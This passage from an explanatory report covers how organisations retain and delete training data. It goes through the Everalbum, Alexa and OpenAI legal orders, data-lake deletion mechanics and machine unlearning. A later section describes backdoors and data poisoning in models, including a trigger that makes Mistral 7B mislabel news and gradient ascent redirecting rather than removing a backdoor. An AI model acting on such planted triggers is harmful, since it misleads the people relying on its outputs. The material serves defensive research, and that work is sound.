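More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) presents a theory in which successive models trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset instead of getting steadily worse. The theory covers only simplified networks, and a stable dataset may still lack some of what the original contained. By contrast, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research to argue that collapse also affects large models and that even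 a very small share of generated data can contribute to it. Bounded error and this sensitivity could both be real, since a little generated text might make every model somewhat worse without making each one worse than the last.

### Stale text that is still worth keeping

A rolling window drops old data as new data arrives. A company that trains its language model only on pages from the latest two years no longer uses anything people wrote before chatbots became common. New human writing still enters the training set, but the company may be unable to tell it from generated text. Shumailov and colleagues warn that developers without access to older crawls, or to large amounts of new human writing, may find it increasingly hard to train good models.

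Old text can protect against collapse even when its facts are outdated. An encyclopedia snapshot from 2018 gives the wrong heads of government for many countries, but it still contains rare subjects, unusual phrasing and other variety that generated text tends to lose. If text has kept aging at the rate Valavi and colleagues measured, in 2026 the snapshot would still have about half its original value for predicting words.

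The text may not even need to be written by people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as their original data. In that experiment, the protection came from keeping a fixed collection that later models could not alter. Human text still matters for a commercial model because the model is supposed to reflect how people write, and because a fixed collection of generated text would preserve any faults it started with.

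A company could keep a dated archive of older text and reserve a set share of every training run for it, such as the 10% in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues. The right share for a large model is unknown. Too much old text could make the model less accurate about the present, so the company would also need recent, reliable sources. The archive's lineage should record when each page was collected, because a crawl from 2018 can't contain the output of a model released in 2023.

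The argument does not apply directly to the payment processor, because no model writes its customers' payments. The processor's reasons to keep old records are that some frauds are rare and some labels arrive late, and both reasons weaken as the records age. A stolen archive of public web pages would also reveal much less than ten years of card payments, although either may contain personal data that the law requires the company to delete.

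## Legal orders to delete training data and to keep it

A regulator can order a company to delete records, and sometimes the models it trained on them. A court can also order the company to keep records, even ones its users have asked it to delete.

### Two orders to delete

Everalbum, a Californian company, ran Ever, an app for storing photos and videos. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, announced a settlement with Everalbum over two alleged deceptions, which it finalized that May.

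The first concerned face recognition. According to the FTC, Everalbum added a feature in 2017 that grouped photos by face and was on by default. From July 2018 to April 2019, the company told users that it would not analyse their faces unless they chose this, but only users in three US states and the European Union had that choice. It also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to make four datasets for developing face recognition. Everalbum used technology developed with one of these datasets in the app and in services it sold to businesses.

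The second concerned Everalbum's promise to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that until at least October 2019 the company had deleted none of them.

The Amazon case concerned its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2023), the main allegation was that Amazon had by default kept children's voice recordings indefinitely since at least May 2018. KTTN's *Amazon to pay $25 million penalty for alleged violations* adds that Amazon sometimes failed to delete recordings and location data when users asked, and did not tell them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act lets companies keep a child's data only for as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected it. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in the FTC announcement that the law does not let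 companies keep such data "forever for any reason, and certainly not to train their algorithms".

Both companies settled, on different terms.

| | Everalbum, 2021 | Amazon Alexa, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data to delete | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts, and face data derived without consent | Inactive child accounts, and certain voice recordings and location data |
| Existing models | Destroy any that Everalbum had developed with users' face data | No destruction announced |
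| Future training | Only with users' express consent | Not with data that customers have asked Amazon to delete |
| Payment | None | $25 million civil penalty |

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and 90 days to destroy the models, and required a sworn statement for each. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid nothing, but each later violation could have cost it up to $43,280.

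The order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. It set no minimum share, so even a model trained mostly on public images had to be deleted. Everalbum could keep the numerical descriptions of a person's face if that person now consented, but the order made no such exception for models. Such terms would be severe for a company that retrains every night. A similar order covering the imaginary payment of 1 March from the first section would apply to about 90 models. If each model was warm-started from the previous one, the order could arguably apply to every model since.

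Deletion orders can include models because a company could otherwise delete the data and keep what it had gained from it. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum settlement "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep their algorithms, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* points to an earlier exception, a 2019 order that also covered algorithms. It was against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had collected information through a Facebook app.

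The Alexa order mostly restricted Amazon's future use of data. It bars Amazon from using data covered by a deletion request for "the creation or improvement of any data product", as quoted in EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids’ Privacy Violations*. The agencies announced no duty to destroy models that Amazon had already trained on children's recordings, so the company may have kept much of the benefit. The $25 million penalty was small by comparison, equal to less than half an hour of Amazon's sales in 2023, when its revenue was about $575 billion.

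### European rules on storage and erasure

The FTC acted after companies had allegedly broken promises or a law about children. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long any organisation may keep personal data (information about an identifiable person), regardless of what the organisation has promised.

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for a data lake. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. The article sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to choose one and be able to justify it. It may keep data for longer if it does so solely for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or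 statistics, and protects the data properly.

The payment processor could probably justify keeping payment data for the 210 days that its labels and training window require, but would struggle to justify ten years in case old payments might one day improve a model. Accounting law may require it to keep some payment records for years, but that would not by itself justify leaving them where the training job can read them.

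Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or it processed the data unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if, for example, it needs the data for legal claims, European or national law requires it to keep the data, or erasure would seriously impair scientific research.

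Neither article mentions trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed them in its Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. Some developers had argued that a model contains only weights and therefore no personal data. The board replied that this depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

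- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- that anyone could obtain such data by putting questions to it, whether or not they were trying to

The developer has to show this with evidence, such as tests of whether attackers can recover training records. A model that can reproduce a news article almost word for word, as Llama did in the Atlantic Council's experiment, might also reproduce a home address that appeared often enough in its training data.

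The opinion says that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can impose a fine, order deletion of some or all of the training data, or in some cases order deletion of the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even though the training was unlawful. The Everalbum order, by contrast, covered a model because of the data used to train it, whether or not anyone could recover a face from it.

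The opinion guides regulators, and courts may disagree with it. The law may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would confirm that companies can develop AI on the basis of "legitimate interests", which do not require consent. Another would narrow the definition of personal data by making it depend on whether the organisation holding the data could realistically identify the person. The proposal kept the storage limitation principle and the right to erasure.

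### A court order to keep deleted chats

In the United States, a company that is sued must stop deleting evidence relevant to the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of articles to train its models. ChatGPT's logs are relevant because they could show how often it reproduces those articles for users.

In January 2025 the newspaper and other news publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its logs. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said that it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from 13 May onward, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

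OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order suspended these removals for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most businesses that use its models through their own software. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers whose contracts require OpenAI to store nothing.

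OpenAI objected the next day, writing to Wang that the order would make it disregard "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). It later told the district judge, Sidney Stein, that nothing in the evidence justified such a broad order. It also warned that keeping deleted chats longer would create new data breach risks, The Decoder reports. Wang said at a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

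Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He thought the court could reasonably infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If so, the surviving chats would understate infringement, much as the fraud model's records leave out the outcome of every payment it blocked. But this was an inference, and people also delete chats about their health, work and relationships.

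OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, and said it could not use them for anything except meeting its legal obligations. The order therefore made OpenAI keep chats for longer, which increased the amount of data a thief could steal, but it did not add to the models' training data and so did not increase the risk of poisoning.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement between the two sides. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI says the remaining chats date from April to September 2025. They probably start before the May order because chats deleted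 in the second half of April would still have been in OpenAI's systems when the order came.

Exempting European users from the American court's preservation order removed much of its conflict with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. Article 17 lets a company keep data to meet a legal duty, but only a duty under EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims instead. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 had no comparable right under federal law to make OpenAI erase it.

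### Disputes over the preserved logs

The two sides then argued about how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* puts the newspaper's first demand at 1.4 billion. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI estimated that the smaller sample would take 12 weeks to prepare and the larger one 36. It cited a computer scientist who considered the smaller sample statistically valid. The Times wanted the larger one partly to trace trends over time.

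Both arguments have some force. If one chat in 100,000 reproduced a protected article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such chats, enough for a fair estimate of the overall rate. But that is only about eight a month over the two years in question, too few to detect anything but a large change in the rate.

The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million chats as a first step, but OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. Wang ordered it to do so, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the data.

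To remove those details, OpenAI made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat, in the first version, which it delivered in December 2025. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a less heavily redacted version in January. In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million chats. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text.

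In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the lawsuit began and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). More than a million of the 20 million chats chosen for the sample had reportedly disappeared before OpenAI could produce them, and it had to substitute others. The publishers also allege that OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them, and concealed that it could search the rest. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions.

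These are one side's allegations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). But Wang had already found that OpenAI's main witness on the subject was not properly prepared, as *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports. She had also said in February that it was an open question whether OpenAI had complied with her May order. News outlets had reported no ruling on the July request by early December 2026. The main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, was also undecided on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

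### Five years for chats used in training

In August 2025, while OpenAI was still under the preservation order, Anthropic chose to keep some users' chats longer. It had previously kept consumer chats for 30 days and had not normally trained on them. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), Anthropic keeps chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business accounts, and applied only to new or resumed chats. Existing users had until 8 October to choose whether to allow training.

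*Anthropic Privacy Update* (2025) gives model training and safety improvements as Anthropic's reasons for keeping chats longer. Both are plausible. A model can take more than a year to develop, so a chat deleted after 30 days cannot be available throughout. Someone who misuses a model may also spread the activity over many months or accounts, and investigators with only a month of chats could miss the pattern.

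Critics focused on how Anthropic obtained permission. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) points out that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users opted in, but now required them to opt out. Anthropic may also still process some content from people who refuse. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) describes the notice shown to existing users, which had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". Users who clicked "Accept" without reading further agreed to both training and five years of storage. heise online's *Opt-out required* called the extension drastic and noted that Anthropic had previously set itself apart from competitors by not training on such chats.

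A single setting controls both whether Anthropic trains on a user's chats and how long it stores them, so a user cannot let Anthropic train on a chat this month without also letting it store the chat until 2030. The user can delete individual chats, and Anthropic then leaves them out of future training, but this does not change models it has already trained.

If chats arrive at a steady rate, a store that keeps them for five years holds about 61 times as many as one that keeps them for 30 days, so a thief could copy far more. With the longer period, chats planted to poison training data could remain available to several generations of models, but investigators would also have more time to notice that the accounts behind them were working together.

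### Where long and short retention conflict

The main argument for keeping data longer is that some questions arise only later. If a model harms someone, an auditor may need the exact records it learned from. Undoing a slow attack such as the fraud ring's requires a snapshot from before it began. To test whether a group of records caused a behaviour, researchers have to repeat the training with and without them, so they need all the other records too. A month of data may also contain no examples of rare kinds of fraud or misuse.

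Deleting data sooner also limits what can be stolen or put to new uses later. The customers whose AI chats hackers stole from Fireworks would have been safer if the company had kept no copies, as it had promised Notion. People who asked ChatGPT for help with a letter or an illness did not expect their words to become potential evidence in a copyright case between two companies. Unlike a promise about how a company will use data, a short retention period protects against uses the company did not foresee.

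A company can avoid much of this conflict by keeping fewer records, or less of each one. To find out which models used a payment, it needs the payment's identifier and a list of models, but not the buyer's address. To study rare frauds, it can keep the confirmed ones and a small sample of everything else. If 100 of the processor's 100,000 daily payments are frauds, those frauds and 1% of the rest make up about 1.1% of the total. A company can also put records it is legally required to keep in a separate store, as OpenAI did, where neither the training job nor most employees can reach them.

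These measures fail when a later question depends on details the company has removed. If nobody had recognised a fraud before the processor deleted the other records, its sample would omit most of that fraud. OpenAI's first set of redacted chats protected users but made the logs useless as evidence. Exact reproduction is harder still, because a company cannot erase a person's records and also keep a complete copy of the training data that included them. A person who wants private messages erased generally has a stronger claim than a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment exactly.

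Destroying a model has a similar drawback. Once Everalbum had complied with its order, outsiders could no longer test whether its models had worked worse for some groups of people or whether faces could be recovered from them. The FTC accepted that loss but let Everalbum keep material that a court or another law required, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. Within 30 days after that requirement ended, Everalbum had to confirm under oath that it had deleted the material. Wang's order to OpenAI instead ran "until further order of the Court", so a user who deleted a chat that summer could not find out when it would actually be erased.

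## Following one deletion request through the store and its models

Suppose that on 1 May the cardholder from the running example, who reported the 1 March payment as fraud, asks the processor to delete its record of that payment. The law requires the processor to comply, and the processor has already moved the few details it needs for its accounts to a separate store. By then the payment has been used in 61 nightly training runs, and copies of its record exist in many places besides the payments table.

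### Deleting one row from a table

A table in a data lake consists of large files, each with many thousands of rows, and the software does not edit these files in place. By default, according to Delta Lake's *What are deletion vectors?*, it deletes a row by copying the file's other rows into a new file, which replaces the old one in the table's current version. If the table uses deletion vectors, the software keeps the file and adds a marker so that later queries skip the row. This avoids rewriting a file of perhaps 500 megabytes to remove one payment, but the payment is still in the current file, where anyone with a key to the storage can read it.

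Iceberg also uses copy-on-write by default, as Apache Iceberg's *Configuration* shows, but Databricks notes that all Iceberg version 3 tables include deletion vectors.

With either method, earlier snapshots still list the old file, so it stays in storage until a cleanup job removes it. Databricks' *Remove unused data files with vacuum* and Apache Iceberg's *Spark Procedures* give the default waiting periods before cleanup.

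| What remains after the deletion | Default wait before cleanup |
|---|---|
| Delta Lake data files that the current version no longer uses | 7 days |
| Delta Lake log of changes | 30 days |
| Iceberg snapshots | 5 days |
| Iceberg snapshots that a tag or branch refers to | No limit |
| Iceberg files that no snapshot lists | 3 days |

The waiting periods for data files and snapshots are minimums, and the files remain until the cleanup runs. Databricks can run it automatically on the tables it manages. If an engineer tags the Iceberg snapshot used to train an important model so they can recover it later, the payment record in that snapshot is also kept indefinitely.

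In a Delta table with deletion vectors, when the processor deletes the row on 1 May, the row is only marked as deleted. The same day, the processor runs a purge command, which rewrites the file without the payment but leaves the old file for earlier versions of the table. The cleanup command, VACUUM, can remove the old file on 8 May. If the processor ran VACUUM with its default settings straight after the purge, the command would skip the old file as too recent.

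For privacy requests, Databricks suggests setting VACUUM's threshold to the moment the purge finished. This removes the payment sooner, but it also ends access to the table's older versions. If the threshold is very short, VACUUM can delete files that a long-running job has written but not yet committed.

Routine maintenance may not purge the row. Microsoft's *Delta Lake deletion vectors* explains that the usual command for tidying files automatically purges a file only if more than 5% of its rows are marked as deleted. In a file of 100,000 payments, one deleted row could stay until 5,000 others were also marked, unless the software rewrote the file for another reason.

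Smaller traces can remain too. For each file, Iceberg's metadata stores the lowest and highest values in each column, with text cut to 16 characters by default. If the cardholder's e-mail address came first alphabetically in its file, part of it would stay in the metadata until the old snapshots expired. Computers that recently read the table may also hold the deleted file in a disk cache until someone restarts them.

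### Backups, derived tables and labels

VACUUM does not delete copies in backups, and it may not permanently delete the table's own files. If the storage service keeps earlier versions of every file to protect against intruders, a deleted file can be recovered until the service's own retention period ends.

A backup made on 30 April also contains the payment. Editing one row in a backup is usually impractical, so the processor might let the backup expire after 90 days, on 29 July. If it restored the backup in June, the payment would return to the live table. The processor therefore needs a list of deleted payment numbers so that it can delete those payments again after every restore, and it has to keep the list at least as long as the oldest backup.

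The cleaned table has its own copy of the payment, and the dispute label is probably in another table. An investigator may have exported a set of confirmed frauds, and the modelling team may have fixed a test set in March to compare later models. Confirmed frauds are rare, so analysts most want to keep these records. The cleaning job also counts how many times each card has paid in the past day. If the thief used the card again on 2 March, the count in that payment's row still shows that there was an earlier payment. Databricks warns that materialized views, which store query results, also need purging.

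*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an old address passes from a customer's record into a profile summary and then into a cached answer. It also describes an experiment on two AI assistants with long-term memory. Researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, then deleted the raw conversations but not the summaries made from them. The assistants scored 0.20 and 0.22 on a leakage scale where 0 means that nothing came back. Writing new summaries roughly halved the scores, and deleting the secrets from both the conversations and the summaries brought them to zero.

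### Destroying an encryption key

Encryption can deal with copies that the processor cannot find or edit. The processor would create a separate key for each cardholder, encrypt that person's details with it before they enter the lake, and store the keys in another system. To delete the details, it would destroy the key, which would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in old snapshots and backups.

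Iceberg's built-in encryption is too coarse for this because its settings provide for one master key per table, and destroying that key would erase everybody's payments. With separate keys, the training job would need the right key for each of the nine million payments in a 90-day window, and analysts could no longer search the encrypted columns normally.

The method fails wherever a readable copy exists. A model cannot learn from encrypted details, so the training job decrypts them first. Any decrypted file or derived table the job leaves behind survives the destruction of the key, as does whatever the model has learned. The key system also needs backups, since losing a key by accident would destroy good data. If those backups last 30 days, the processor can restore the key for 30 days after destroying it. And if a thief copied both the data and the key in April, the thief can still read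 the data after the key is destroyed in May.

### The 61 models that learned from the payment

If the processor trains from scratch, deleting the row on 1 May keeps the payment out of that night's run. Even without the request, the payment would have left the 90-day window by 30 May, within the month that European law normally allows for a response. But the 61 earlier models still exist as saved files, and the processor has to delete or at least stop using them.

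With a warm start, deleting the payment stops it from adding new influence but doesn't remove the influence it already had. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain that each training update depends on all earlier ones, and that no efficient calculation can isolate what one record contributed. By the first section's simplified formula with ρ = 0.99, about 40% of the payment's 1 May influence would remain after another 90 nightly runs. It would take about 15 months to fall below 1%, long after the last backup had expired.

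The processor could instead load a checkpoint from before 1 March and repeat the later training without the payment. Retraining once from scratch would be simpler, and inexpensive for a fraud model that trains in two hours. Retraining a large language model from scratch for every request would be far too expensive for its developer.

### Retraining only one part of the model

For models that take a lot of computation to retrain, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which limits in advance how far one record's influence can spread. The developer divides the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, sharing no information between them. The models vote on each new case. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the record. With 20 equal shards, this means retraining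 on 5% of the data.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If k deletions fall at random among S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards and 20 deletions handled together, this comes to about 12.8 shards, or 64% of the data. With 60 deletions it is about 95%, which fits the researchers' finding that sharding saves time only if there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards.

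To save more time, the developer divides each shard into slices. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, with a checkpoint saved before each new slice is added. If the deleted record was in the last of 50 slices, the developer repeats only the final step, which is about 4% of that shard's training. For a record in a random slice, the developer repeats about two-thirds of the training on average. Twenty shards of 50 slices produce 1,000 checkpoints, and the developer has to replace every one that the deleted record influenced.

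Sharding can make the combined model much less accurate, because each shard's model learns from fewer examples. Bourtoule and colleagues compared SISA with full retraining, using 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletions | Retraining speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
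| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 categories | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 points, but sharding then provides no way to delete any of those other images from the model. Sharding reduces accuracy most on rare cases. If the processor split the 9,000 frauds in its window among 20 shards, each model would see about 450, and a type of fraud with only ten examples would be missing from about 60% of the shards. The processor would also gain little from sharding, since it already retrains on everything each night.

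Sharded retraining is a form of exact unlearning, meaning the result is statistically the same as if the developer had never used the record. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that this guarantee holds only if people's deletion requests do not depend on the models they have seen. If people ask for deletion because of what a published model revealed about them, the remaining data is no longer randomly divided among the shards. The paper restores a guarantee by choosing the records for each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none.

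### Adjusting a finished language model

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of a finished model without retraining it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the records to be deleted, making the model worse at predicting them. Developers usually combine it with normal training on other data so that the model keeps its general abilities.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard for success. An adjusted model should be hard to distinguish from one retrained without the record. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any set R of possible models,

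P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(adjusted model in R) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal untraining, and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. The cardholder's request calls for untraining. A model that was never trained on the 1 March payment might still score it as fraud because it was trained on similar ones, so a correct score does not show that the removal failed. A wrongly labelled example is more revealing, such as a photograph of a cat labelled as a chair, because a model will probably repeat that mistake only if it was trained on that photograph.

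Retraining a large model for comparison is usually too expensive, so researchers use indirect tests. In membership inference, testers try to tell from the model's output whether a record was in its training data. They may also rephrase or translate questions about the deleted information, or train the model a little further, to see whether the information returns.

Whether a deletion appears to have worked can depend on the test. Xu and colleagues describe how researchers deleted 100 items from a medical assistant's searchable memory and, approximately, from its model's weights. Searches of the memory then found none of the items, and the membership test's score fell from 0.637 to 0.552, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the assistant still answered 73% of the questions about the deleted items correctly. Some of those answers could have come from general medical knowledge, and without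 a retrained model for comparison, the 73% does not show how much the assistant still remembered.

Removed information often returns under harder tests, but how often depends on the method, the model and the tester's effort. *REBEL* (2026) cites an experiment in which rephrased and translated questions recovered a large fraction of the suppressed facts. Instructing a model to withhold information, without changing its weights, works especially badly for large deletions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), such methods scored close to zero for forgetting as the number of records grew, so the researchers left them out of their adversarial tests.

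*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearning methods by removing facts from a version of Llama 2 and then training it on the same facts again. The model quickly relearned facts removed by gradient ascent or either of two other common methods. The paper's own method slowed the relearning, though less than retraining without the facts did. The test is demanding, because a company that had deleted its copies of the data could not train on them again by accident.

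Training on unrelated data can also bring removed information back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) traces this to new data whose sentence structure is similar to that of the removed text. In a model that trains continuously, a later night's data could undo a removal that passed its tests. Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after later updates.

Older versions of a model can also undermine a deletion. Xu and colleagues warn that comparing versions can expose what the developer removed, and *REBEL* cites an attack that extracted data even after supposedly exact unlearning. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

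On this evidence, a developer can promise to delete its own copies of a record, leave it out of future training and withdraw older models by a set date. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists guarantees of forgetting among the unsolved problems, so a developer should not promise that a large model adjusted to forget the record retains no trace of it.

### Removing poison with the same methods

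The cardholder's request identifies one record, but a processor that discovers the fraud ring wants to remove a pattern, including whatever the model learned from purchases that investigators have not found. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the pattern unlearning, and it amounts to untraining only if the processor has found every poisoned record.

Retraining from scratch, the best remedy for a deletion request, can therefore fail against poisoning if some of the poisoned records are missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers altered 1% of a training set and then retrained without 80% of the altered records, but the harm remained. If the processor found 80% of the ring's 270 payments in its 90-day window, 54 would remain.

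Another technique, selective synaptic dampening, reduces the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. In the same research, it removed one kind of image backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned records. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Other results are less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods, assuming the owner had already identified the poisoned data. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000, and success varied widely with the type of attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that current methods offer little benefit over retraining.

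Gradient ascent can also redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label any article containing it as "sport". Gradient ascent makes "sport" less likely when the trigger is present, but the topic probabilities must still add up to one, so the trigger may now produce "business". A test that checks only for the original "sport" error would then pass.

To avoid this, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. The paper compares the results with those of a model retrained on clean data. The new method beat the best existing one in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In one of the hardest cases, Mistral 7B sorted news articles and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure. Its accuracy on articles with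 the trigger was 46.8% after the new method and 45.9% after the best older one, against 78.5% for the retrained model. The new method has to infer the trigger from suspicious examples, so it may fail if the defender misses them, and it has no formal guarantee of removal.

### What the processor could prove

An auditor can confirm that the old file is gone and search the remaining tables for the payment's number. Databricks also records each VACUUM in the table's log, although on Amazon's cloud this logging is off by default for some tables. Log entries last only 30 days by default, so the processor would have to save the VACUUM entry elsewhere as evidence. The processor can also show that it destroyed its own copy of an encryption key, but not that nobody else had copied the key.

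Xu and colleagues propose that a company report two figures for the places where deleted information might survive, the share it has tested and the share that passed. If the processor listed 20 places, tested 18 and found no trace of the payment in 17, the figures would be 90% and 85%. A forgotten spreadsheet that nobody listed would not lower either figure, so both are reliable only if the lineage is good.

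To prove that a model no longer depends on the payment, the processor has to show how it trained the model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that models trained on different data can end up with the same weights, so inspecting the weights cannot establish which records the processor used. Retraining from scratch on a snapshot without the payment proves removal if the training code worked correctly and the records of the run are accurate. The cardholder cannot check either condition and has to trust the processor or an outside auditor. Sharded retraining can give the same assurance if the processor has kept the shards separate.

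If the processor keeps a warm-started model or adjusts its weights, it can only estimate how much the payment still influences the model. The removal has failed if a test recovers the payment's details, but a test may find nothing only because it was too weak.

It is even harder to estimate how many other buyers the earlier models blocked because of this payment. The processor would have to retrain those models without the payment and compare the new decisions with the old ones, which it can't do if it has already deleted the old snapshots to comply with the request.

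## The 2025 security-agency guidance applied to a retrained model

If the processor had kept a trustworthy record of its data from the start, it could more easily repair its models and prove how it trained them. *AI Data Security* is largely about how to keep such a record. Six security agencies issued it on 22 May 2025: the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and cybersecurity centres from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

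NSA and its partners wrote this guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. In its announcement, NSA (2025) singled out people who run systems for the Department of Defense. The advice is voluntary, and little of it is specific to government, so a payment processor could follow it.

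Three of the ten recommended practices help an organisation tell whether its data is genuine: using reliable sources and recording where data came from, checking that it has not changed in storage or transit, and signing every revision. Four more protect data from intruders through trusted computing systems, access controls, encryption and certified storage devices. Another two limit what the organisation reveals, by masking personal details and wiping drives before reuse or disposal. The last is to keep repeating the risk assessment.

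### Signing data when it arrives

A digital signature is a short code computed from a file's hash and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. The agencies recommend signing data on arrival and recording every later change in an append-only ledger, a log where people can add entries but cannot alter or remove existing ones. Whoever changes a record signs the new version.

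The 1 March payment would produce at least two entries. The processor signs the raw event when it arrives. When the cardholder complains on 20 April, the curation job adds and signs a second entry with the fraud label, leaving the first in place. Before each night's run, the training job checks that the stored data still matches what the processor signed. If it doesn't, the agencies advise aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

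The agencies also recommend signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break. Dahme (2026) explains in *Poisoned Acoustics* that an attacker could copy signed records now and forge false ones years later, once such a computer exists. The danger is greater for a ten-year archive than for payment records that leave the store after 90 days.

### How a hash tree covers a billion records

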